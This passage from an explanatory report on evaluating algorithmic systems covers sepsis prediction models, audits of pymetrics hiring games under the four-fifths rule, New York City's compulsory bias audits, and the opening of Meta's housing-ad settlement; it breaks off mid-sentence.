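Dutta and colleagues avoided it by running the model silently, without showing clinicians its scores, during 198,494 visits and stays at Mass General Brigham in the north-eastern US. The AUC was 0.89, and it did not fall when they counted only scores before orders for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores before the first lactate order. They concluded that accuracy did not fall significantly before clinical recognition, which seems too generous, since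 lactate was the most common first order in the earlier Michigan data.

Their study also shows that a model with a high AUC can still produce mostly false alarms. The AUC rose to 0.94 under the definition the US government uses for hospital quality reporting. Yet only about 7% of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 11% under Sepsis-3, because fewer patients met the government's definition.

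Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found that the choice of method had an even larger effect. They analysed 31,951 hospital visits and stays in the Boston area. Using each patient's peak score gave an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for each true one. But for patients with sepsis, this method used only the eight hours before onset, so it ignored any earlier false alarms. When the researchers instead checked every hour whether a recent high score was followed by sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one.

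Many hospitals mute repeat alerts for several hours to spare their staff. In a simulation with eight hours of muting, the AUC dropped to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later, correct ones. These results may be worse than a typical hospital would see, since Tuttle and colleagues tested the general version of the model. Studies of locally trained versions found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.86 for predictions over the next 4 to 12 hours.

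Even a genuine early warning may come too late to be useful. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of real sepsis cases and said when they would start antibiotics, which was on average seven hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. The new model's median warning at the four health systems ranged from 1.9 to 10.3 hours before onset.

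### Finding out whether patients benefit

An alert helps a patient only if someone reads it, learns something new from it and starts a treatment that works better when given earlier. A hospital can test the first steps with little effort. Before launch, it can run the model without showing staff the alerts and count only the scores that precede any sepsis-related order. After launch, it can record how many alerts each nurse or doctor receives per shift, how many they dismiss, and how often an alert leads to a new decision.

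The hospital should measure time to treatment from the patient's arrival, because measuring from the alert leaves out patients the model missed. It also needs a comparison group, ideally created by randomly choosing which patients' alerts to show. Counting antibiotics given to patients who turn out to have no infection would measure one harm of false alarms.

The evidence is mixed on whether the original model speeds up treatment. In one study, described in ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*, septic patients got antibiotics faster and spent fewer days in hospital when their physicians received alerts. In another study, of just over 200 emergency patients, the model made little difference to how quickly patients got antibiotics (The Hospitalist, 2022).

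Deaths are the most important outcome, but the death rate can fall without fewer patients dying. Dutta and colleagues discuss a before-and-after study in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after an alert based on the original model went live. They warn that greater awareness of sepsis may have led staff to diagnose milder cases. If 20 of 100 diagnosed patients die, the death rate is 20%. If staff also diagnose 50 patients with mild sepsis who would have survived anyway, the rate falls to 13% with the same 20 deaths.

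Sepsis alerts in general look more promising. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a meta-analysis of 18 studies of various alert systems, found a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals had introduced one. Studies that count deaths only among diagnosed patients can still be misleading, because diagnosing more mild cases lowers the death rate even if no additional patients survive. A hospital can avoid this problem by counting deaths among everyone it admits.

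A recent study of a different Epic score, the Deterioration Index, looked at deaths among inpatients generally. RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, had set up the score so that a high value automatically called a rapid response team. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) reports that mortality was 18% lower with the automatic calls. The teams were also called out more often (Cheng, 2026, *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*), so any benefit required additional staff time.

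## The hiring tests that passed their audit: pymetrics

Audit results for pymetrics, a company that sells hiring tests, depended on whether evaluators looked at all its clients' jobs together or at one job at a time. Pymetrics trained its models to satisfy the four-fifths rule, and academics who audited the process in 2020 confirmed that it did. In 2026, another team applied the same rule to millions of real applications and found that the models for many jobs fell short of it.

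### How games became recommendations

Pymetrics began in 2013 and now belongs to Harver, another hiring-software company. Pymetrics asks applicants to play short online games instead of judging them by their CVs. In one game, players pop balloons, and the company uses their choices to measure their tolerance for risk. Other games measure traits such as planning, altruism and processing speed. Nobody wins or loses, because the company is interested in how people play.

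Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), describe how pymetrics built a model for each client:

1. The employer chose its high performers in a job, typically 50 to 100 people, and they played the games.
2. Pymetrics drew a comparison group from its database of earlier players, to stand in for the people who might apply.
3. A learning algorithm used measurements of play, 64 of them in the code the auditors saw, to tell the two groups apart.
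4. A data scientist ran the model on a third group, usually more than 10,000 earlier players who had disclosed their race and gender, and compared the groups' pass rates.
5. If the lowest pass rate was less than four fifths of the highest, the data scientist looked for a different combination of measurements and tested again. If no model was both predictive and compliant, pymetrics asked the employer to reconsider its choice of employees or abandoned the model.

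Race and gender were never inputs to a model, but they affected which model pymetrics chose. An applicant's score reflected how closely their play in the games resembled that of employees the employer already valued, which is a proxy for how well the applicant would do the job.

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues later obtained the scores, which run from 0 to 1, for *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026). They count a score above 0.5 as "recommend" and a lower one as "do not recommend", as pymetrics does in its own research. Some employers used more categories. On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications. Each position attracted about 2,400 applications, so a hiring manager was unlikely to look at the ones that were not recommended.

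### The four-fifths rule

*The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins and Chen, 2024) traces the rule to Californian guidance from 1972. Its drafters wanted a statistical test but thought that the officials enforcing the guidance could not realistically run one. Some drafters favoured a threshold of 70% and others 90%, so they compromised on 80%. In 1978, federal agencies included the rule in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. One of these agencies, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), faced up to 80,000 investigations a year and needed a quick way to find the serious cases.

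The rule compares the impact ratio, s ÷ s_max, with 0.8, where s is a group's selection rate and s_max is that of the most selected group. In a small pool of applicants, a ratio below 0.8 could easily arise by chance, so investigators often add a significance test. Bommasani and colleagues use this one:

z = (s_max − s) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n + 1/n_max)]

Here n and n_max are the numbers of applicants in the two groups, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. A z of 1.96 or more is significant at the usual 5% level.

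*Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (Raghavan and Kim, 2024) gives the example of firms that select 30% of men and 20% of women, a ratio of 0.67. If ten men and ten women apply to one of these firms, it hires three men and two women, and replacing one man with a woman would reverse the result. The z-statistic for the difference in selection rates is 0.52. With 100 applicants of each sex it is 1.63, still not significant, and with 1,000 of each it is 5.16.

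Failing the four-fifths rule is neither necessary nor sufficient to establish disparate impact under US law. An employer can be liable for disparate impact if a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. Applicants first have to show a disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business, and applicants can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative. The four-fifths rule bears only on the first step, and even there courts usually give more weight to significance tests.

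Pymetrics itself blurred this distinction by calling the 0.8 ratio "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC" in the documentation for Audit-AI, its free testing software. Watkins and Chen criticise the software for this. Audit-AI had more than 20,000 downloads by early 2022.

The ratio also depends heavily on how selective an employer is. In another of Raghavan and Kim's examples, a firm that hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants fails with a ratio of 0.75. A firm that hires 90% and 73% passes with 0.81, even though its gap is 17 percentage points and the first firm's is half a point.

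An employer can therefore raise the ratio by lowering the pass mark. The Federalist Society's *Is the Disparate Impact Doctrine Unconstitutionally Vague?* describes a test that 80% of white applicants and 63% of a minority group pass, for a ratio of 0.79. If the employer lowers the mark until 95% of white applicants pass, about 87% of the minority group will pass, and the ratio rises to 0.92. Yet the minority group's failure rate rises from 1.85 times the white rate to 2.6 times. More minority applicants pass, which may help them, but if the employer interviews people in order of their scores, the change may not affect who gets the job.

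Raghavan and Kim are more worried about what happens when developers build models to satisfy the rule. A developer can have a computer find the most accurate model with a ratio of at least 0.8 without learning why the groups score differently. The developer also has a reason to stop there, because applicants will find it harder to bring a case against a model that passes the expected test. Pymetrics aimed somewhat higher, instructing data scientists to choose the least biased model when several were equally predictive, according to documentation quoted by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*.

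### Federal enforcement since 2025

The federal government is retreating from disparate-impact liability, the legal theory behind the rule. In 2025, President Trump questioned it in Executive Order 14281. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the commission has sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines on avoiding inadvertent discrimination in hiring, probably the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule.

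The commission is also filing fewer lawsuits overall. The employment law firm Littler (2026) counted about 97 on substantive issues in the year to September 2026, similar to the year before, but that total covers every kind of discrimination. Disparate impact remains part of the Civil Rights Act, and applicants can still sue. HR Dive mentions an ongoing case in which applicants allege that tools from Workday, another vendor, discriminated against them.

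### The audit that pymetrics passed

Wilson and colleagues at Northeastern University carried out their audit in the summer of 2020. Pymetrics funded it through a grant to the university, which it paid in full before seeing the findings. The auditors published the contract and budget, and kept the right to publish unfavourable results after giving the company 30 days to fix any problem. Four of the eight authors of the 2021 paper worked for pymetrics but, according to the paper, did not materially write or alter the audit's methods or results.

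The auditors checked whether pymetrics' process produced models that met the four-fifths rule as the company interpreted it. They examined the code and the files for seven completed models. Pymetrics had picked five of these at random from recent work and a sixth because the client had asked for extensive changes to the bias test. Only the seventh came with the data used to build it, and the auditors spent most of their time on that one.

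The auditors found that the code calculated the ratio correctly and did not use demographic data in training. They also tried to get a biased model through the process by manipulating the data on a client's employees, but every attempt failed. The software would not have stopped a data scientist from releasing an untested model. To prevent that, pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist. The auditors considered these safeguards reasonable.

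The auditors also checked how pymetrics handled missing data. When players skipped part of a game, pymetrics filled the gap with the typical value for all players. This could have skewed the results, since some groups had more gaps than others and the groups often played differently. The auditors tried other ways of filling the gaps and found that the impact ratios barely changed.

The auditors concluded that they were "comfortable stating that pymetrics passed the audit". This meant that the company followed the process it described and that the process produced models with ratios of at least 0.8 on its own test data.

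The auditors disclosed what they had left out. They had agreed in advance not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule or examine combined groups such as Black women. They did not assess whether the games predict job performance, and they could not establish whether the people in the test group resembled those who would later apply for each job. Pymetrics said that it checked its models every year against real applicants and replaced any that failed. The auditors considered this a reasonable safeguard but did not audit the checks.

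### Four million applications

Pymetrics gave Bommasani and colleagues records of 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, covering December 2018 to December 2022. The company could ask them to remove confidential information from their paper but could not veto its publication.

Before testing each position separately, the researchers pooled all the applications and found no adverse impact, as pymetrics' own researchers had reported. The models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90.

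| Group | Selection rate, all positions pooled | Ratio to white rate | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Hispanic/Latino | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

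Black applicants submitted 39,986 applications, about a quarter of their total, to the 82 positions with adverse impact on them. If they had been recommended at the same rate as the most selected group in those positions, another 11,513 of those applications would have been recommended. The equivalent figure for Asian applicants is 29,320. Adverse impact by gender was much rarer, affecting women in 17 positions and men in one.

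### How the average hid the gaps

A simple example shows how a pooled ratio can look perfect when neither job passes. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white applicants apply for each of two jobs:

| | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| First job | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 1.00 (the white ratio is 0.75) |
| Second job | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 |
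| Both jobs pooled | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 1.00 |

The first job has adverse impact on white applicants and the second on Black applicants. Both differences are statistically significant, but they cancel out when the figures are pooled. A Black applicant turned down for the second job gains nothing from the first job having favoured other Black applicants.

Pooling results across jobs can hide a gap even when every job disadvantages the same group. Suppose 90% of white and 70% of Black applicants are selected for an easy job, and 30% and 20% for a hard one. Both jobs fail the four-fifths rule. If each group has 100 applicants, and 90 of the Black applicants and 50 of the white applicants choose the easy job while the rest choose the hard one, 65 Black and 60 white applicants are selected overall, so the pooled figures make Black applicants look better off.

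In Smith (2026), *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, compares their findings to a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs. Pooling the jobs would cancel out these opposite effects, but the researchers' figures suggest that this explains only part of the result. Very few positions had adverse impact on white applicants, so jobs that strongly favoured Black applicants over white ones must have been rare. The many jobs with small gaps probably diluted the large gaps in others, and the pooled ratio of 0.90 shows that Black applicants did somewhat worse overall.

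The 1978 guidelines call for assessing adverse impact job by job, so the separate analysis is closer to how regulators meant the rule to work. Bommasani and colleagues recommend separate analysis for all audits of hiring software, and warn that New York City's guidance for its mandatory bias audits appears to call for pooling the data.

### How firm the findings are

Testing hundreds of positions will produce some false alarms. A test at the 5% level flags about one in twenty comparisons where there is no real difference, which would be almost 40 of 772 positions. To allow for this, Bommasani and colleagues used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. They ranked the results by p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large. They then found the last result in the ranking whose p-value was no more than

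(its rank ÷ the number of tests) × 0.05

and counted only the results up to that point as significant. This keeps the expected false discovery rate, the share of flagged results that are false alarms, to 5% or less. Without the correction, 136 positions (17.6%) would have shown adverse impact on Black applicants instead of 82. The uncorrected figure may still matter to an investigator who looks at only one employer.

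The missing data on race are a bigger problem. About 60% of applicants had no recorded race, and the researchers tested only positions where at least 30 people had reported theirs. They argue that their results are therefore underestimates, since they could not count positions with too little data or affected applicants who did not report their race. The totals probably are underestimates, but the percentages could be too high or too low if people who disclose their race differ from those who do not. In 2020, pymetrics told its auditors that more than 75% of players completed its demographic survey. Employers could prevent pymetrics from asking, which may explain some of the difference.

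Bommasani and colleagues know which applicants the models recommended, but not whom the employers hired. They also do not know how well the models predicted job performance or whether a fairer model would have worked as well, and an employer could try to justify a disparity on these grounds. Many of the positions may not have been subject to US law, since only 55% of the employers had their accounts in North America. The results therefore identify jobs that would merit investigation under the US standard, but do not establish that any employer broke the law.

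Bana suggests that employers let a random sample of applicants through the first stage regardless of their scores and see how they fare. This would give employers evidence on whether the people their model rejects would have done worse.

Nobody has established why models that passed their tests showed adverse impact in use. The applicants for a particular job may have differed from the large group on which pymetrics tested the model, and even a small difference could push a model that only just reached 0.8 in testing below that threshold. Bana guesses that some behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. She points out that taking risks means something different to a person living at the poverty line. Pymetrics also trained its models on employers' existing staff, who may not have been very diverse.

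The retraining may also have narrowed the gaps, but the data include no models built without the fairness test for comparison. Harver did not respond when Lichtenberg (2026) asked it to comment for *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*.

### Rejected by every employer

Even an audit of each position would not show whether different employers reject the same people. Suppose two employers each reject half of their Black applicants and half of their white applicants. Both have an impact ratio of 1.0 whether they reject different people or exactly the same ones, but in the second case half of the applicants have no chance at either firm.

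Pymetrics' applicants were at risk of this because the company reused their game results for 330 days, so someone who applied to a second employer in that time did not take a new test. Employers usually had different models, but 42 models served more than one company. An applicant rejected by one of these models would get the same score at any other company that used it.

Bommasani and colleagues call it "systemic rejection" when an applicant gets no recommendation from any position they apply to. To judge whether it was unusually common, they calculated how often it would happen if the positions made independent decisions. If the selection rates are s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_k, the probability of rejection by all k positions is:

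(1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − s_k)

If each position independently rejected half its applicants, which is more than the average in the data, about 6% of people who applied to four positions and 0.1% of those who applied to ten would get no recommendation. The actual rates were 10% and 4%. The 4% is only about 20 people, because 522 applicants made exactly ten applications. But the observed rate was higher than independence would predict for every number of applications the researchers examined.

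Part of this excess could arise because people who keep getting rejected have more reason to keep applying. In a simulation that avoids this problem, pymetrics ran 495 models on a random sample of applicants, with usable results for 939, so the researchers could see the outcomes of applications that people had never made. At least 52 models recommended each applicant. But when the researchers drew models at random from those each person might plausibly have encountered, it took 25 applications to bring the risk of systemic rejection below 0.1%. Ten would have been enough if the models' decisions had been independent.

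It is less clear whether the software is to blame, because some applicants may be poorly suited to many jobs, and separate human recruiters might also reject them repeatedly. For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which researchers sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. The rejections closely matched what would be expected if each company had decided independently. But the researchers had designed the fictitious applicants to be equally appealing, which removed the differences in ability that could lead several employers to reject the same person. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how often human recruiters would agree about real applicants.

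To measure systemic rejection, an auditor needs records that track the same person across employers. The EEOC's annual workforce reports contain only totals for each company, and Law360's *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports* describes a proposal to abolish even these reports. Vendors have the necessary records, but pymetrics shared its data voluntarily. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage other companies from doing the same. They suggest that legislators consider requiring vendors to give researchers access, as the EU already requires of the largest online platforms.

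## New York City's compulsory bias audits

New York City requires employers to publish an annual bias audit of some kinds of hiring software, whereas Pymetrics could have kept its records private. The city council passed the requirement in November 2021, and enforcement began in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first law in the world to mandate bias audits of commercial algorithms.

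### What employers have to publish

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a score, category or recommendation, if this output substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined that condition narrowly in its rule. The output meets the condition only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

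Before using such a tool, an employer must have had it audited within the past year by an auditor with no financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice that it will use the tool. The notice must explain how to request an alternative, but the employer does not have to provide one.

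The rule also prescribes the metrics. If the tool selects applicants, the auditor reports each group's selection rate and impact ratio. If it scores them, the auditor reports each group's "scoring rate", the share of the group that scores above the median of the whole sample, and divides that rate by the highest group's rate. Auditors calculate these ratios for two sexes, seven categories of race or ethnicity, and the fourteen combinations of the two, so a complete audit has 23 ratios. The law does not cover age, disability or pregnancy.

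Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio that a tool must meet. Guidance in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) confirms that employers need not act on the results, although other laws still prohibit discrimination. The rule includes a sample audit of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". In it, 25% of Asian women score above the median, compared with 75% of Hispanic men, for a ratio of 0.33. An employer with that result could publish it and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144.

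### What 116 audits reported

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) tried to collect every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. Several of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on hiring discrimination. The city keeps no public list, so the team spent hundreds of hours searching employers' careers pages and auditors' websites. Some employers had overwritten their old audit by posting a new one at the same web address. One report disappeared before the team saved a copy.

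They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering a particular tool and position. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published one.

At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits, though no ratio comparing only men and women was that low. With up to 23 ratios per audit, a very small group can be enough to produce a low one. In the rule's sample audit of a résumé-screening tool, the only ratio below 0.8 is for Native American women, of whom the tool selected 7 out of 17.

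The rule lets auditors omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, to avoid ratios that depend on a handful of people. As a result, some groups rarely appear. In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, employers had left out 20% of the ratios for this reason, mostly those of Indigenous groups.

Auditors also disagreed about how to calculate the ratio. More than half of the audits (54%) included a ratio above 1, which should be impossible if auditors compare every group with the group that has the highest selection rate. These auditors mostly used a different comparison group, which makes a tool look less biased. Suppose three groups have selection rates of 60%, 50% and 42%. The third group's ratio is 0.70 when compared with the first group, but 0.84 when compared with the second.

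### Other employers' applicants, and invented ones

An employer can rely on an audit that pools data from many companies if the employer contributed some of the data or has never used the tool. The companies may have hired for different types of jobs. As the pymetrics data showed, a pooled ratio can look fine while many individual positions fall short. In 62% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not tell which positions were involved.

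Pooling employers' data causes another problem because employers use the same scores differently. One may interview everyone in the top half, while another interviews only the top tenth. Readers of a published audit usually could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted it. Reports on HireVue's tools from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to contain some of the same results.

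About 16% of the reports used "test data", meaning anything other than records of the tool's actual use. The rule allows this when there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit. The department has not defined that phrase, and it set no requirements for test data because it wanted to let good practice develop. One audit used applicant scores from a random number generator. Random scores give every group the same chance of being above the median, so the impact ratios will be close to 1 in a large sample however biased the tool is. In another audit, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

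### Applicants whose race or sex is unknown

Missing demographic data, which limited the pymetrics study, is also common in the published audits. In 83% of them, race or sex was unknown for some applicants, and several had more applicants with missing data than without. The rule requires auditors to leave these applicants out of the ratios and report how many there were.

Gerchick and colleagues used those counts to calculate how far the true ratios could differ from the published ones. Suppose a group has n known applicants, of whom the tool selected k, and there are x applicants whose group is unknown. If all x belonged to this group, its selection rate would lie between two extremes:

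k ÷ (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (k + x) ÷ (n + x)

On the left, the tool rejected all the unknown applicants, and on the right it selected them all. Dividing both rates by the selection rate of the most selected group gives a range for the impact ratio.

The city's sample résumé audit has 250 applicants of unknown sex or race. It lists 390 Black applicants, of whom the tool selected 170, and 797 white applicants, of whom it selected 412 (51.7%). If race was missing for all 250, the possibilities for Black applicants include:

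| Assumption about the 250 | Selection rate of Black applicants | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as the rule requires | 170 ÷ 390 = 43.6% | 0.84 |
| All Black, none selected | 170 ÷ 640 = 26.6% | 0.51 |
| All Black, all selected | 420 ÷ 640 = 65.6% | 1.27 |
| 38 Black, none selected | 170 ÷ 428 = 39.7% | 0.77 |
| 38 Black, all selected | 208 ÷ 428 = 48.6% | 0.94 |

The last two rows are calculated as if Black applicants made up about 15% of the unknown group, the same share as in the known group. Across the published audits, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 if all the applicants with missing demographic data belonged to one group, and 28% if they were distributed like the known applicants.

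Even the 28% is a worst case, since it assumes that the tool rejected every unknown applicant in the group. In the city's example, the ratio would drop below 0.8 only if the tool had selected at most six of the 38 (16%), compared with 44% of the Black applicants who gave their race. Such a large difference seems unlikely, but a much smaller one would matter in an audit with more missing data. If half of the Black applicants had not given their race, a selection rate of 39% among that half would bring the ratio below 0.8.

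Employers cannot guess missing race or sex data from names, because the department does not allow inferred data. But they know how the tool treated the applicants who gave no answer, and Gerchick and colleagues want audits to report this too. Suppose the tool had selected 120 of the 250 applicants who gave no answer. At most 130 of them could be rejected Black applicants, so the lowest possible ratio would rise from 0.51 to 0.63, with the other groups' rates held constant. That still leaves a wide range, so persuading more applicants to answer is the better remedy.

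Some auditors reached confident conclusions despite missing data. One declared that tools had "passed" even though race or sex was unknown for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor recorded a failure.

### Why the median is the wrong cut-off

Scoring rates have a different flaw, which would remain even if every applicant disclosed their race and sex. Few employers interview everyone in the top half. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and the employer interviews those who score above a high cut-off:

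| | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio for group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the median | 500 (50%) | 500 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Above the employer's cut-off | 120 (12%) | 60 (6%) | 0.50 |

The employer would publish the ratio of 1.00, although applicants in group B were half as likely as those in group A to get an interview. The two groups' scores need not differ much for this to happen. If both follow a bell curve with the same midpoint, group A's scores need only be about a third more spread out.

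The median can also hide a gap when one group scores lower overall, because a lower pass mark raises the impact ratio. If both groups' scores are equally spread out but group B's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower, the ratio will be about 0.85 at the median but 0.70 for an employer that selects only the top tenth. The published figure is therefore likely to understate the gap most for employers that select very few people.

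The department's first draft used a different metric, which compared groups' average scores. In *Local Law 144*, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argued that neither metric could reliably detect bias, because each ignores differences elsewhere in the distribution of scores. They worked for Holistic AI, which became one of the most frequent auditors under the law. Gerchick and colleagues recommend reporting disparities at all points in the distribution. At a minimum, an auditor could calculate the ratio at the cut-off each employer uses, which would require data from that employer.

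### When a missing audit proves nothing

Wright and colleagues had 155 students at Cornell University look for audits as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. In late 2023 the students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted a report. Most of the employers were ones that hire Cornell graduates, so the figures may differ for other kinds of work.

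The researchers could not establish that any employer without a published audit was breaking the law. Such an employer might not use automated hiring software. It might use the software but give more weight to an interview, in which case it does not need an audit. Or it might have commissioned an audit and decided not to publish it. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders cannot tell whether an employer is violating the law because the employer decides whether the law applies and does not have to explain its decision. Of 26 employers that replied to a survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company posted an audit with a long disclaimer saying that the law did not cover its tool.

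Null compliance also makes the published ratios hard to interpret. Nine of the 386 ratios in the reports (2%) were below 0.8. The paper elsewhere gives the share above 0.8 as 96%, which does not quite match this count, but either figure is surprisingly favourable. In a companion study, auditors said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Some had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Another employer took down, without explanation, a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups.

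Employers have a financial reason to publish only good results. The fine for using a tool without a published audit is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a low ratio could become evidence in a discrimination case that costs far more. Federal regulators have not promised any protection to employers who publish.

Still, some employers do publish unfavourable numbers. Gerchick and colleagues found a ratio below 0.8 in about half of the audits they examined. The 2% figure is so much lower partly because it counts individual ratios, whereas Gerchick and colleagues counted audits with at least one low ratio. The city's sample résumé audit would count as unfavourable by their method, even though 22 of its 23 ratios, or 96%, are above 0.8. Neither study can show how biased hiring tools in New York are on average, or whether the law has made them fairer.

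### Enforcement

In a December 2025 audit report, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective." According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department responsible for enforcement. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the hotline told one test caller to complain to the employer accused of the violation.

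The department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and how companies posted the results. The department took the 32 companies from lists of published audits compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, so its review excluded any employer that had ignored the law completely and published nothing.

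The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising better handling of complaints, closer review of audits and more use of the city's technical experts. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. This is a serious omission, since a rejected applicant is unlikely to know what software an employer used or how much the score counted.

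Enforcement may become tougher. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff, a new research division, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The city council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

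Employers also have grounds for complaint. DLA Piper says that whether the law covers a tool depends heavily on the facts of each case, and employers must work this out while other jurisdictions add rules of their own. The pro-business Washington Legal Foundation (2026) points to Illinois, where employers have had to give notice of AI use in employment decisions since January 2026. A clearer definition of which tools need an audit would help employers and the researchers who cannot tell who is complying.

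### What publication has made possible

Despite these faults, the law has given outsiders numbers they would not otherwise have. Gerchick and colleagues turned the audits into an open dataset, and the Comptroller could check the department's work because the reports were public. It was possible to calculate how much the missing data might matter only because the department, in response to public comments on its draft, had added a requirement to disclose the number of unknown applicants.

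Some auditors want the law to require more of them. The audit firm Eticas built software to automate the required calculations, and *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) reports that this work exposed problems with the data, the metrics and the choice of demographic groups. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), by another group of auditors, argues that mathematical measures alone cannot capture the effects of bias. These auditors also examine how a company governs its tool and assesses the risks, which they consider a precondition for analysing the ratios rigorously. Auditors would earn more from broader audits, but the published reports support their case.

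The EU's AI Act classes software for recruitment and promotion as high-risk and puts most of the duties on the developer, whereas New York puts them on the employer. Developers must manage risks, examine their data for possible bias, document the system's accuracy and design it so that people can oversee it. Employers must assign competent staff to oversee the system, and must tell applicants that they are using it. The Act does not require anyone to calculate an impact ratio or publish results by race or sex, and developers of hiring tools can generally certify their own compliance without an outside auditor. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has reportedly postponed them until December 2027.

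## Meta's agreement to even out who sees housing ads

New York's law requires employers to publish impact ratios but does not say how high they must be. A settlement between the US government and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, set targets. From 2023, Meta had to keep the sex and race makeup of the audience for most housing ads close to a calculated benchmark. It met the targets, but they were based on total views rather than the number of people who saw each ad. When outside researchers tested Meta's system, ads usually reached fewer people for the same money.

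The dispute goes back to 2016, when ProPublica revealed that Facebook let housing advertisers exclude African Americans and others from their audiences. In 2019 the Department of Housing and Urban Development charged the company with breaking the Fair Housing Act, which bans discrimination in housing and housing ads. The U.S. Department of Justice sued in June 2022, in its first case about algorithmic bias under that law, and settled within a week. In the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay $115,054 and to stop offering housing advertisers a tool that found users similar to their existing customers.

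Meta had already restricted advertisers' choice of audience, but its own software still decided who within that audience saw an ad. Whenever a user scrolls to a spot reserved for advertising, the ads aimed at that user compete in an auction. The ad with the highest total value wins:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely a user is to click on an ad or respond in another way. If Meta predicts that white users are more likely to click on an ad for a flat, it will show them the ad more often, even if the advertiser wanted to reach everyone. The settlement required Meta to build a Variance Reduction System to shrink such differences.

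### How the settlement measures a gap

The benchmark starts from the eligible audience, meaning everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and saw at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. An impression is one display of an ad. For each group, Meta calculates two ratios:

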